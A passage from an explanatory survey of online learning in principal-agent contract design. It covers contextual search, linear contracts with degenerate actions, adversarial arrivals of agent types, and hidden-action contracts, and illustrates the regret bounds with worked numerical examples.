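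This search, like the one in IPA, works only if every answer is correct. Liu and Ratliff have a different algorithm for an agent who is still learning his own rewards, with regret of order d^(4/3)·T^(2/3).

### Computing the centroid

Scheid and colleagues simulated only the version with fixed actions. They did not run Contextual IPA, which they describe as tedious to implement. The main obstacle is computing the centroid, which is easy in two or three dimensions but #P-hard in general, and no known method stays fast as d grows.

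An approximate centroid is enough. Lobel and colleagues estimate it by taking a random walk inside the region and averaging the points visited, and they find the narrow directions by fitting an ellipsoid. They prove that this version needs the same order of tests and runs in polynomial time, meaning its computation grows no faster than some fixed power of d and T. But that power is large. With five features and T = 10,000, by their formulas, each centroid takes around 10²⁹ steps of the random walk, before constants and logarithmic factors. A practical version would have to use a much rougher centroid than the proof requires, and no experiments show how well that would work.

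### Cheaper searches

Later research on the same search problem has produced better methods. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021) describes one that pads the region on every side before measuring its volume, so that a long thin region no longer counts as small. *Optimal Contextual Pricing and Extensions* (2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose total loss is of order d log d, however long the game lasts. That total counts each error by its size, whereas the two-payment test costs the principal about 3 or more however close her estimate is, so she could not achieve the same total just by switching to the newer search.

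*Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows that the principal can avoid the expensive tests if she already knows her own rewards and the agent is free to do nothing. She chooses an amount p to keep and offers him, for each action, her reward minus p, or nothing if the reward is below p. She then earns p from any action she pays for, and he chooses the one with the largest joint surplus, so she doesn't need to know which it is. If p is too high, he does nothing. She therefore only has to find the highest p he will accept, which is the same problem a seller faces when setting a price. Her regret is of order d log log T, plus a term that does not depend on T, and log log T is still only 2.6 at a million rounds. The scheme works only if she can set a separate payment for each action.

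## When no contract can induce some actions

A principal often cannot set a separate payment for each action. For instance, a platform that offers jobs to freelance workers may give them all the same percentage of whatever a job earns. Feng and colleagues study a principal who can offer only this kind of linear contract. She still sees which action the agent takes, but she chooses only x, the share of her reward that goes to him. In some rounds, no share will get him to take a particular action, and this limits what she can learn about its cost.

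In the main model, action a earns the principal a deterministic reward r_a, which she knows in advance. It costs the agent c_a, which she does not know. If the contract gives the agent a share x of the reward, he gets x·r_a − c_a and she keeps (1 − x)·r_a. He can also do nothing, which costs nothing and earns nothing. As in the previous section, the available actions change from round to round. The agent's cost for each action is a weighted sum of the action's d features, and the principal has to learn the weights. Each round may bring a new agent, but all agents have the same weights.

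### An action the agent never takes

To the moderate and large efforts in the running example of Dütting and colleagues, Feng and colleagues add an action that costs 1.6 and earns 3.2. The agent never takes it, because a moderate effort costs him less and earns more. The outcome is less obvious for an action that costs 1.6 and earns 5:

| Share | Moderate effort (earns 4, costs 1) | Extra action (earns 5, costs 1.6) | Large effort (earns 6, costs 2) | He chooses |
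|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | nothing |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | moderate effort |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | either effort |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | large effort |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | large effort |

The agent prefers the extra action to the moderate effort only at shares above 0.6, and at those shares it prefers the large effort to both. If the principal could pay for actions directly, slightly more than 1.6 for the extra action would be enough. Raising the share doesn't work because it also makes the other actions more attractive, especially those with the largest rewards.

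Feng and colleagues call such an action degenerate. Here the extra action is degenerate whenever it costs more than 1.5. If it cost 1.3, the agent would take it at a share of 0.3 and the principal would keep 3.5, compared with 3 from either of the other two actions. She can find out whether the agent would take the action at some share. But if he never does, she can't tell whether it costs 1.6 or 10, because he would make the same choices at every share in either case.

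### Two cases where learning is cheap

With only one action besides doing nothing, the game amounts to setting a price. Suppose a buyer values an item at v. Feng and colleagues treat a purchase as an action with reward 1 and cost 1 − v, so posting a price p is equivalent to offering a share of 1 − p. A low enough price always produces a sale, so the purchase is never degenerate.

The cautious price search mentioned earlier loses only on the order of log log T because a price slightly too low loses the seller far less revenue than one slightly too high. Kleinberg and Leighton published it in a 2003 paper that, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*, began the study of learning from posted prices. The appendix on the one-dimensional case in *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (2018) is a convenient source for the details.

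If Kleinberg and Leighton's seller knows the buyer's value to within 1/16, the seller offers a price only 1/256 above the bottom of that range, whereas binary search would offer the middle.

- If he buys, she loses at most 1/16 on the sale and moves the bottom of the range up by 1/256. This can happen at most 16 times before she reaches the top, so she loses at most 1 on all these sales together.
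- If he refuses, she loses one sale, worth at most 1. But she now knows his value to within 1/256, and she begins a new stage with steps of 1/65,536.

She therefore loses at most 2 in each stage, and each stage shrinks the range to its square or less. Once the range is narrower than 1/T, she offers its lower end for the rest of the game and loses at most 1 more. Starting from a range of 1/2, she needs at most four stages when T = 10,000, for a total loss of at most 9. Squaring the number of rounds adds only one stage, whereas it would double the length of a binary search, so regret grows like log log T. No method can achieve a better rate. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) restates Kleinberg and Leighton's lower bound: for every algorithm, there is some buyer's value at which regret is at least a constant times log log T.

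Changing features do little harm to the seller. With two actions and d features, Feng and colleagues achieve regret of order d log log T + d log d by converting the problem into one of pricing products with features.

The other easy case has any number of actions, but the same costs and rewards in every round. *Optimal No-Regret Learning for One-Sided Lipschitz Functions* (Duetting, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2023) proves that the principal can then learn the best share with regret of order log log T. The constant does not depend on how many times the agent switches between actions as the share rises. As in pricing, mistakes in one direction are safer. A larger share never moves the agent to an action with a lower reward, so if rewards are at most 1, offering ε more than the best share costs the principal at most ε. Offering slightly less than the best share may move the agent to an action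 with a lower reward. According to *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (2025), the log log T rate relies on more informative feedback than the principal gets when the agent's action is hidden.

Degenerate actions do no harm in a fixed game, because an action that no share can induce now will never be inducible, and the principal does not need to know its cost. When the features change, however, such an action may later become the best one, and its cost will then depend on the same unknown weights.

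### A known job that masks the comparison

Feng and colleagues show that three actions and two features are enough to rule out log log T regret. Their proof uses an adversary, an imaginary opponent who chooses the features in each round to make learning as hard as possible. The adversary can leave the agent's weights undecided until the end, as long as some set of weights explains every choice the agent has made.

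The platform example illustrates the construction, here with the paper's numbers for T = 10,000. Each worker can do nothing, take a familiar job or take a new one. The platform knows that the familiar job earns 0.5 and costs the worker 0.25. He takes it at a share of 0.5, which leaves the platform with 0.25. The new job earns 0.525. Its cost is its length in hours multiplied by the worker's hourly cost, which the platform knows only to be between 0.433 and 0.866. The adversary makes the first new job 0.607 hours long, so the platform knows only that it costs the worker between 0.263 and 0.526.

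Without the familiar job, the platform could search this range efficiently. For example, offering a share of 0.75 would show whether the new job cost more or less than about 0.39, the middle of the range. But when the familiar job is available, the worker takes it at that share whether the new job costs 0.3 or 0.5. At a share of x, the new job pays him only 0.025x more than the familiar one, so he prefers it only if it costs at most 0.25 + 0.025x. Even if the platform gave him everything the new job earned, he would not take it at a cost above 0.275.

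Feng and colleagues call this contextual action degeneracy, which means that the features make an action degenerate for most of the weights that the principal still considers possible. The table shows what the platform can do about it.

| Share offered | Platform keeps, if the new job costs 0.263 | Platform keeps, if it costs more than 0.275 | Rise in the lowest possible hourly cost, if he takes the familiar job |
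|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 (familiar job) | 0.250 | none |
| 0.518 | 0.253 (new job) | 0.241 | almost none |
| 0.6 | 0.210 (new job) | 0.200 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0 (new job) | 0 | 4.6% |

At a share of 0.5, the platform earns a safe 0.25 but learns nothing. It can test whether the new job is cheap by offering a larger share. Whenever it does, the adversary has the worker take the familiar job, so the platform overpays him and rules out only the lowest hourly costs. The adversary then makes the next new job slightly shorter, which brings its lowest possible cost back to 0.263, and the platform faces the same choice again.

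In pricing, one refusal can eliminate most of the range. But here the platform would need 16 rounds at a share of 1 to test every hourly cost up to 0.866, losing 0.25 per round, or 4 in total. Smaller shares don't help much, because at 0.6 the platform would need about 90 rounds and lose about 4.5 in total.

The adversary decides on the worker's hourly cost according to how often the platform tests.

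- If the platform goes √T = 100 rounds in a row without offering 0.518 or more, the adversary sets the hourly cost at the lowest value still possible. The new job was then the better one in all 100 rounds, and the platform missed about 0.0031 each time, or 0.31 altogether.
- If it never waits that long, it makes at least 100 tests. The adversary sets the hourly cost at the top of the range, so the familiar job was best all along. Each test cost the platform at least 0.0089, or about 0.9 in total, unless it used larger shares to test the whole range, which costs at least 1.8 by Feng and colleagues' estimate.

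The difference between the two jobs' rewards, here 0.025, determines how much regret the adversary can force. If the difference is smaller, the platform loses less by ignoring the new job but has to pay more to learn about it. Feng and colleagues set the difference at T^(−1/4)/4, which makes both losses grow like T^(1/4), and prove that no algorithm can keep its regret below T^(1/4)/32 against this adversary.

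The paper describes the separation from pricing as double-exponential, which is accurate for the growth rates. At realistic horizons, though, the lower bound on regret is tiny, about 0.3 for 10,000 rounds and 1 for a million. It would exceed the most that Kleinberg and Leighton's seller can lose only after about 30 billion rounds. The principal's actual regret may be much higher, but this proof does not show that it must be.

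With more features, a cheap action can be hidden in more directions. For d features, Feng and colleagues use four actions and a set of well-separated directions in the space of possible weights. The number of these directions grows exponentially with d, and each test removes only a small cap from the region in one of them. Regret is then at least of order T^(1/2 − 1/(2d)), which is T^(1/4) for two features and T^(2/5) for five, and approaches √T as d grows.

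### Offering more than the best case requires

Since the principal can no longer count on a refusal to remove a large part of the region, Feng and colleagues give her a different algorithm. It assumes the best about the agent's costs until his choices show otherwise. In each round:

1. For each available action, she finds the smallest share that could induce it under any weights she still considers possible. She picks the action that would leave her with the most, and calls the corresponding share x*.
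2. She offers x* + δ, where δ is a margin chosen in advance, or 1 if that is smaller.
3. If the agent takes an action that earns at least as much as the one she wanted, she leaves the region as it is. If he takes one that earns less, she removes all the weights under which he would have preferred the action she wanted.

In the platform's best case, the new job costs 0.263, so x* is 0.518. If the platform offered exactly that share and the worker still took the familiar job, it would rule out only the most favourable hourly cost. Adding a margin δ ensures that a disappointing choice rules out a range of costs of at least some minimum width. If the agent does what the principal hoped, overpaying by δ costs the principal at most δ, because it is safe to err toward a larger share.

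The principal can lose up to a full reward on a bad surprise, so the proof has to bound the number of bad surprises. As in the previous section, volume alone is a poor measure of progress, because the region may be long and thin. Feng and colleagues instead add up the region's intrinsic volumes, which include its volume and, apart from a scaling factor, its surface area. Every surprise on which she loses much more than δ reduces this total by at least δ^(2d)/d, so the number of such surprises is at most of order 1/δ^(2d) for a given number of features. In the other rounds she loses on the order of δ. Choosing δ to balance these two sources of loss gives regret of order T^(1 − 1/(2d+1)), or T^(4/5) with two features.

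The principal still learns, but very slowly. With two features and a million rounds, the formula sets δ at about 0.14, so she gives away 14 percentage points more than her best-case estimate. Her regret is then guaranteed to be at most about 690,000. With fewer than about 160,000 rounds, the guaranteed limit is larger than T, the most she could lose.

### Is pessimistic regret a fair measure?

Feng and colleagues prove this guarantee for a stricter measure than ordinary regret. Ordinary regret compares the principal with someone who knows the agent's true weights. Pessimistic regret compares her, in each round, with the most she could have earned under any weights consistent with what she had seen so far:

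pessimistic regret = sum over all rounds of (best payoff under any weights still possible − her payoff)

The true weights are always among those still possible, so pessimistic regret is never smaller than ordinary regret, and any upper bound on it also applies to ordinary regret. The principal can also calculate pessimistic regret as she goes along, without knowing the true weights. Feng and colleagues note that most earlier research on pricing with features bounded this quantity without naming it. In the two-action game, the best achievable rate is the same for both kinds of regret, of order d log log T + d log d.

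With more actions, pessimistic regret may count payoffs that were never available as losses to the principal. Suppose that the worker's hourly cost is 0.866, every new job is 0.607 hours long and the platform offers a share of 0.5 in all 10,000 rounds. The platform earns 0.25 each round, the most possible, so its ordinary regret is zero. Its pessimistic regret is about 31, because it never ruled out a low cost for the new job. A principal may have good reason not to find out that cost if doing so would lose more payoff than the information could gain.

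Pessimistic regret is therefore a sound basis for a guarantee, but high pessimistic regret is weak evidence that learning is impossible. Feng and colleagues prove that pessimistic regret must be at least of order T^(1 − 1/d), but the principal need not earn that much less than a fully informed one.

| Features | Ordinary regret is at least | Pessimistic regret is at least | Their algorithm achieves, for both |
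|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(1/4) | T^(1/2) | T^(4/5) |
| 5 | T^(2/5) | T^(4/5) | T^(10/11) |
| 10 | T^(9/20) | T^(9/10) | T^(20/21) |

Feng and colleagues call the pessimistic rate tight at T^(1 − Θ(1/d)) because the exponents in the upper and lower bounds both fall short of 1 by an amount proportional to 1/d. The gap between the bounds is still wide when there are few features, as the first row shows. For ordinary regret the gap is wide at every d, and they leave open whether the principal could achieve √T. They expect that proving this would need a new approach, since the usual one bounds the loss in each round separately and so also bounds pessimistic regret.

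Feng and colleagues also study the reverse problem, in which the principal knows the agent's costs but not the rewards. A research sponsor, for example, may know what each project would cost a team but not what the results would be worth. The sponsor learns a project's value once a team carries it out, so d sufficiently different projects would reveal all the weights. But the lower bounds grow at the same rates as before, because the sponsor can't always get a team to choose a project that would add information.

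All these lower bounds rely on an adversary who adjusts the features after each test. If the features varied at random, the principal could probably learn from some rounds in which no familiar action hid the comparison she needed. Feng and colleagues leave open whether this would bring regret back down to log T or log log T.

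## A different agent each round, arriving in unpredictable order

In all the games so far, the agents have shared the same preferences, even when each round brought a new agent. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who faces several types of agent, each with its own fixed rewards. One agent arrives each round, in an order an adversary fixed in advance. The principal chooses a payment on one action without knowing which type will arrive. Afterwards she sees which action the agent took and what she earned, but not his type. She knows her own reward from every action, so any regret comes from what she does not know about the agents.

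Assuming that an adversary chooses which agent arrives each round is a cautious way to model arrivals that follow no stable pattern. Liu and colleagues give the example of crowdsourcing workers, who share tips in online forums and may all arrive for a job at once.

In their notation, K is the number of types and N is the number of actions. Earlier sections used K for the number of actions.

### The best fixed payment

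Suppose the coffee shop has two types of customer. Both value the famous brand at 0.9, but type A values the own brand at 0.5 and type B values it at 0.8. Type A needs a coupon of 0.4 to switch, while type B needs only 0.1. The owner earns 0.2 on the famous brand and 0.8 on her own, and an indifferent customer uses the coupon.

| Coupon on the own brand | Owner's payoff from type A | Owner's payoff from type B |
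|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If 6,000 of 10,000 customers are type B, a coupon of 0.1 in every round earns 5,000 in total and a coupon of 0.4 earns 4,000. Liu and colleagues measure regret against the best single payment in hindsight, which here earns 5,000. An owner who could recognise each customer's type would earn 5,800, so this benchmark is lower than the one in earlier sections, where the principal was compared with the best offer for each round. But if the customers came in random order, nobody could expect to earn more than 5,000 without recognising their types.

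### When she does not know how the types respond

Liu and colleagues prove that a principal who does not know the types' preferences may have linear regret, even with two types and three actions. Their example has these rewards:

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Type 1's reward | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 + Δ |
| Type 2's reward | 0.2 | 0.2 + Δ | 0 |

Δ is between 0.70 and 0.71. In each round, type 1 arrives with probability 0.4 and type 2 with probability 0.6. If the principal pays exactly Δ for action 1, both types are indifferent between that action and their favourite, and type 1 takes action 1 while type 2 stays with his favourite. If Δ is 0.705, the principal's average payoff is as follows.

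| Payment on action 1 | Type 1 takes | Type 2 takes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.705 | action 3 | action 2 | 0.300 |
| exactly 0.705 | action 1 | action 2 | 0.418 |
| above 0.705 | action 1 | action 1 | below 0.295 |

The principal can learn Δ to within a billionth and still earn no more than 0.3 per round. A game of T rounds has only finitely many sequences of arrivals and responses, so any fixed rule for choosing payments can produce only finitely many payments. Δ can be any number in the interval, so it is almost certainly not one of those payments. Even if she chooses payments at random, she loses at least 0.116 per round, or 1,160 over 10,000 rounds.

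The principal's regret is linear in this example because she does not know one switching payment exactly. She did not know it exactly in Scheid and colleagues' game either, but there overpaying by 1/T cost her only 1/T. Here, the slightest overpayment moves type 2 from an action that earns her 0.5 to one that leaves her with less than 0.3. The unpredictable order is not the cause, because the types arrive at random with fixed probabilities. Nor is her inability to see who arrived, since the proof also holds when she learns each agent's type after the round.

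A seller who faces many kinds of buyer avoids this problem because a slightly low price still loses little revenue, as *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers* (2025) notes. The coffee shop owner avoids it too, because a slightly overgenerous coupon can only attract more customers to the coffee she wants to sell. Even without knowing the customers' preferences, she could try a fine grid of coupons and keep her regret to order T^(2/3). Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli prove the same rate in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) for two hidden actions and adversarial types that differ only in their cost of effort.

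The example is also fragile. If type 2 needed one millionth more than type 1 to switch, any payment between the two thresholds would work, and the principal could find one by binary search in a few dozen rounds. Linear regret requires thresholds that coincide or differ by far less than that. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases in a related game, where a leader commits to a randomised strategy instead of a payment. It assumes that payoffs have at most L bits and that the best strategy does not depend on hitting a single point. A leader who sees each follower's type can then achieve regret of order √T, but one who sees only the follower's action may still have regret of order 2^(2L), about 2^64 for 32-bit payoffs.

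Paying on two actions also removes the difficulty in Liu and colleagues' example. Suppose the principal knows that Δ is between 0.700 and 0.701, and offers 0.702 on action 1 and 0.003 on action 2. Type 1 takes action 1, and the small payment on action 2 keeps type 2 there. She earns about 0.417 per round, within 0.003 of what she would earn from the best fixed payment on one action. More generally, *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) proves a regret bound for unknown types who arrive at random. If each action has its own outcome, the result covers this game and gives a rate of T^(3/4) for three actions.

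### When she knows the responses but not who arrives

Suppose the principal knows, perhaps from past sales, how every type would respond to every payment, but doesn't know who will arrive. Liu and colleagues solve this problem in two steps.

The first step is to reduce the continuous range of payments to a finite list. A coupon of 0.25 attracts the same customers as a coupon of 0.1 and gives each of them 0.15 more, so the owner has no reason to offer it. For each action, she only needs to consider the payments at which some type switches to it. With N actions and K types, this leaves at most NK payments, plus the option of paying nothing. If agents do not break ties in her favour, she can add a tiny amount to each payment, at a total cost of at most 1 over the game.

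The list can be shorter when there are many actions. If two payments attract the same types to the actions they reward, the principal can drop the one that leaves her with less. With K types, there are only 2^K possible sets of types, so with three types she needs at most nine options, even if there are 1,000 actions.

The second step uses the fact that each payment on the list has a known payoff from each type. In the shop, the coupon of 0.1 has the payoffs (0.2, 0.7) and the coupon of 0.4 has the payoffs (0.4, 0.4). Let y = (1, 0) when type A arrives and (0, 1) when type B arrives. The owner's payoff from a coupon with payoffs z is then

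z · y = z_A·y_A + z_B·y_B

Over the whole game, the y's add up to the number of customers of each type. These counts determine how well every fixed coupon would have done. For example, a coupon of 0.1 is better than one of 0.4 if more than 40% of customers are type B. The owner therefore has K unknown numbers, however many payments are on her list.

This is an adversarial linear bandit problem. In each round, the learner picks a vector z from a known list, an adversary picks y, and the learner sees only the product z · y. The learner has to choose at random, because otherwise the adversary could predict the owner's coupons. It could then send type B whenever she was about to offer 0.4, so that she earned 0.4 instead of 0.7, and type A whenever she was about to offer 0.1, so that she earned 0.2 instead of 0.4. However she split the rounds between the two coupons, offering one of them throughout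 would have earned her at least 0.12 more per round on average.

Liu and colleagues use an algorithm called Exp3, which gives each payment a weight and usually chooses payments with probability proportional to their weights. It raises the weight of payments that appear to have done well. To correct for trying some payments less often, the principal scales up their observed payoffs. If she offers the coupon of 0.1 with probability 1/10, she counts its payoff ten times. She also has to keep offering the 0.1 coupon when 0.4 looks better, because both types accept 0.4 and she can't learn from their purchases which type came. When the list has more payments than there are types, the result of one offer also helps her estimate the payoffs of others.

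The regret of this method is at most of order

min{ √(KT log N), K√T }

up to logarithmic factors. With 10 types, 1,000 actions and a million rounds, the formula gives about 8,300 if the constant factor is 1. An ordinary bandit algorithm that treated all 1,025 options as unrelated would have a bound of about 32,000.

Liu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. They keep the types' preferences fixed and vary only how often each type arrives, so that one payment becomes slightly better than the others. The principal must try many payments often enough to detect the difference. Since the types in this proof arrive at random, the best achievable rate is no worse for an adversarial order than for a random one.

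The general approach comes from security games. In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) study a defender who assigns patrols to possible targets while known types of attacker arrive in adversarial order. When the defender sees only which target was attacked, their algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3), because it sets aside rounds to estimate how often each type arrives. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) and *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025) achieve regret of order √T by treating similar problems as linear bandits.

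A principal who knows how every type behaves can still do badly if there are too many types. Balcan, Blum and colleagues describe a security game with T rounds and almost 2^(T+1) attacker types. Each new attacker halves the range of strategies that would have stopped every attacker so far, and the defender can only guess which half will remain. Even if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, it loses at least T/2 more than it would have with the best fixed strategy.

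If the principal can pay on several actions at once, her possible offers form an N-dimensional cube. Liu and colleagues divide the cube into regions where every type's choice stays the same. Inside a region, her total payoff is linear in the payments, so the best offer is at a corner, or just beside it if the corner would change someone's choice. They then merge offers with nearly identical payoffs and run the same bandit algorithm, which gives regret of order K√(T log(KT)). They prove no matching lower bound for this case. The method would be hard to run as described, because with five types and 10,000 rounds their bound on the number of remaining offers is about 2 × 10²⁷.

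### When responses change gradually

Real customers may not have exact thresholds, and a slightly larger discount might only make them somewhat more likely to buy. Liu and colleagues therefore also study agents whose choices are partly random. For these agents, if no payment changes by more than ε, the choice probabilities change by at most Lε in total, where L is a constant the principal knows. Greedy agents behave this way if their rewards vary from visit to visit with normally distributed noise.

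The principal no longer needs to know how the types respond. A payment within ε of the best one now earns within (2L + 1)ε of the best payoff, so she can try payments on a grid with spacing ε. With N actions there are about N/ε offers on the grid, and an adversarial bandit algorithm has regret of order √(NT/ε) compared with the best of them. The total is of order

√(NT/ε) + (2L + 1)εT

A finer grid reduces the second term but increases the first. With the best spacing, regret is of order (LN)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For three actions, L = 5 and a million rounds, the best spacing is about 0.003 and the bound is about 64,000, again with constant factors set to 1.

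Smoothness also removes most of the gain from learning in the example that forced linear regret. If normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 affects each of the agents' rewards, a payment of exactly 0.705 no longer separates the two types, and each takes action 1 about half the time. The best payment on action 1 now earns the principal about 0.301 per round, down from 0.418 without the noise and barely more than she gets by paying nothing.

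The guarantee weakens as responses become more abrupt, and it is no better than linear once LN is as large as T. Liu and colleagues prove that the T^(2/3) rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Their proof needs only one type of agent, so the difficulty comes from the unknown response to payments, not from the changing agents. On easier problems, the principal can do better by refining the grid only around payments that look promising. For example, regret falls to order T^(3/5) if her expected payoff is strictly concave in the payment.

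To pay on several actions, the principal needs a grid over the whole cube, with about (1/ε)^N offers. The regret bound is of order L^(N/(N+2))·T^((N+1)/(N+2)), which grows like T^(4/5) for three actions and T^(11/12) for ten. Liu and colleagues give no lower bound for this case. Ai and colleagues have a better rate, T^(3/4) for three actions, for greedy agents with noisy rewards who arrive at random. It is not known whether the principal could match that rate when the order is adversarial.

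## Hidden actions and unrestricted payment by outcome

In every game so far, the principal has seen which action the agent took. When his action is hidden, she can base his pay only on the outcome. For example, a client who hires a freelance translator can tell whether the translation is good, but not how carefully he worked.

There are m possible outcomes, and the principal knows what each one is worth to her, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each round she posts a contract f, which lists a payment between 0 and 1 for every outcome. An agent arrives whose type comes at random from a fixed distribution. He takes the action with the largest expected payment minus cost, chance determines the outcome, and she pays what the contract specifies. She never sees his type, his action or his costs, and she doesn't know what actions he has. If P(f) is the list of outcome probabilities that contract f leads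 to and v is the list of values, her expected profit is

u(f) = P(f)·(v − f)

which is the value minus the payment for each outcome, weighted by its probability. Regret compares her with the best single contract of this kind.

Limiting payments to 1 makes the benchmark easier to reach. Suppose careful work costs the translator 0.2 and wins a prize one time in 100, while careless work never does. A payment of 20 for a prize would cover that cost on average, but a payment of 1 would not. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best contract under such a limit may earn only a tiny fraction of what the best unlimited contract earns.

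### How a small change in payment moves profit

Suppose a good translation is worth 1 to the client and a poor one is worth nothing. Careless work costs the translator nothing and gives a good result 20% of the time. Careful work costs him 0.152 and gives a good result 70% of the time. The client pays a bonus for a good translation and nothing for a poor one. If the translator is indifferent between careful and careless work, he works carefully.

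| Bonus | His payoff from careless work | His payoff from careful work | He works | Her average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.0600 | 0.0580 | carelessly | 0.140 |
| 0.304 | 0.0608 | 0.0608 | carefully | 0.487 |
| 0.310 | 0.0620 | 0.0650 | carefully | 0.483 |

The best bonus is 0.304. If the client tries only whole hundredths, the nearest one is 0.30, which earns her less than a third as much. A finer grid doesn't fix this, because the best bonus may lie just above a grid point however fine the grid is. She also can't find the threshold by a simple binary search, since one poor translation doesn't show that the translator was careless.

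In this example, the principal can protect herself by rounding the bonus up to 0.31, which costs her only 0.004 per round. With three or more outcomes, rounding up may fail. In Dütting and colleagues' running example, the outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7. The best contract pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the others, which gets the agent to make a large effort and leaves the principal with 3.5. If she also pays 0.01 for the outcome worth 1, he switches to a moderate effort, which produces that outcome more often, and her profit drops to about 2.5.

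### Zooming in on promising contracts

*Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014; journal version 2016) was the first paper to treat this game as a bandit problem in which every contract is an arm. The principal posts tasks on a crowdsourcing platform and can pay more for better work. The paper's algorithm, AgnosticZooming, starts with one region containing all the contracts and divides it more finely where profits look promising.

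The algorithm needs a bound on how much profit can vary within a region, which is hard to find when profit jumps. Ho and colleagues assume that of any two effort levels, one always makes better outcomes more likely, and they consider only contracts that never pay less for a better outcome. Under these assumptions, increasing the extra payment for a better outcome raises both the expected value of the work and the expected payment. Let V⁺ and P⁺ be the expected value and payment under the highest-paying contract in a region, and V⁻ and P⁻ those under the lowest-paying one. Profit anywhere in the region then lies between V⁻ − P⁺ and V⁺ − P⁻. Ho and colleagues call the difference between these limits the virtual width.

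For the translator, bonuses between 0.25 and 0.5 have upper and lower profit limits of 0.65 and −0.15, so this region's virtual width is 0.80. Bonuses between 0.5 and 0.75 have limits of 0.35 and 0.175. This second region is just as large, but its virtual width is only 0.175 because the translator works carefully throughout it. Once the client has estimated these limits, she can concentrate on the first region, where a profit above 0.35 is still possible.

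In each round, the algorithm picks the region with the highest optimistic estimate and posts either that region's highest-paying or lowest-paying contract, chosen at random. Once it has sampled a region enough for the virtual width to exceed the sampling error, it splits the region in half along every dimension.

The regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), up to a logarithmic factor, where d measures how many regions remain in contention as the algorithm zooms in. In a favourable case with two effort levels and two quality levels, d is 1/2 and regret grows like T^(3/5), while a bandit algorithm on a uniform grid of contracts can do no better than T^(3/4). In simulations of 5,000 rounds with three different populations of workers, AgnosticZooming matched or beat the uniform grid at every spacing, with the largest advantage when the grid was very fine. A grid with spacing suited to the number of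 rounds did about as well, but a principal may not know the right spacing in advance.

Ho and colleagues measure regret against the best contract on a list that the principal supplies. If the list is a grid, they can bound the gap between the best contract on the grid and the best contract overall only in simple cases, such as the two-quality case. They leave open the general case and how low regret can go.

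### A safe direction

In *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2023) solved the general case without assumptions about effort or the form of the contract. They found that any contract can be changed in one direction without profit suddenly falling.

Suppose the principal moves every payment a fraction α of the way from its current level to the full value of the outcome. The agent then receives his old payment plus a share α of what the principal would have kept under the old contract. He switches to another action only if doing so raises the amount she would have kept, because the old payments alone gave him no reason to switch. She now keeps a share 1 − α of that amount, so her profit is at least 1 − α times what it was.

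In the running example, moving 1% of the way changes the payments from (0, 0, 3) to (0, 0.01, 3.04). The agent still makes a large effort, and the principal earns 3.465, exactly 1% less than 3.5. The middle outcome pays the same 0.01 that caused the drop to 2.5, but this time the payment for the best outcome also rises.

If a contract lies a small distance r off this line, the loss is of order α + r/α. The principal can therefore deviate further from the line as she moves along it, so the contracts that can safely replace the original form a narrow cone.

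Zhu and colleagues cover the space of contracts with such cones. To keep the loss near ε, they need directions about ε² apart but steps of only ε along each direction, which makes about ε^(−(2m−1)) contracts. An ordinary UCB algorithm run on all of them has regret of order

√m · T^(1 − 1/(2m+1))

up to a logarithmic factor. For two outcomes this is T^(4/5).

They also write that the error of a uniform grid can be arbitrarily large, which is true of the grid contract nearest to the best one. But their own bound implies that another contract on the grid is always fairly good. If the grid has spacing δ, the principal can move the best contract √δ of the way towards the full values and then round it to the grid, at a loss of order √δ. To bring the loss down to ε, a uniform grid would therefore need a spacing of about ε², or about ε^(−2m) contracts. The cones reduce that number by a factor of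 1/ε. With three outcomes and a target loss of 0.1, this means about 100,000 contracts instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

Either way, the number grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Chen and colleagues point out that Zhu and colleagues' bound exceeds T, and so guarantees nothing, unless T is exponential in m. With the logarithm included and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound falls below T only after about 5 million rounds for two outcomes and 500 billion for three.

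### Removing the jumps

Ai and colleagues settled the growth rate in September 2026. For any fixed number of outcomes from two upwards, the best achievable regret is of order

T^(m/(m+1))

up to logarithmic factors. The agents may differ in type and may have infinitely many actions. Their only requirement is that each type always breaks ties in the same way.

| Outcomes | Zhu and colleagues' upper bound | Best achievable rate | The two rates at T = 1,000,000 |
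|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(4/5) | T^(2/3) | 63,000 and 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(6/7) | T^(3/4) | 139,000 and 32,000 |
| 5 | T^(10/11) | T^(5/6) | 285,000 and 100,000 |
| 10 | T^(20/21) | T^(10/11) | 518,000 and 285,000 |

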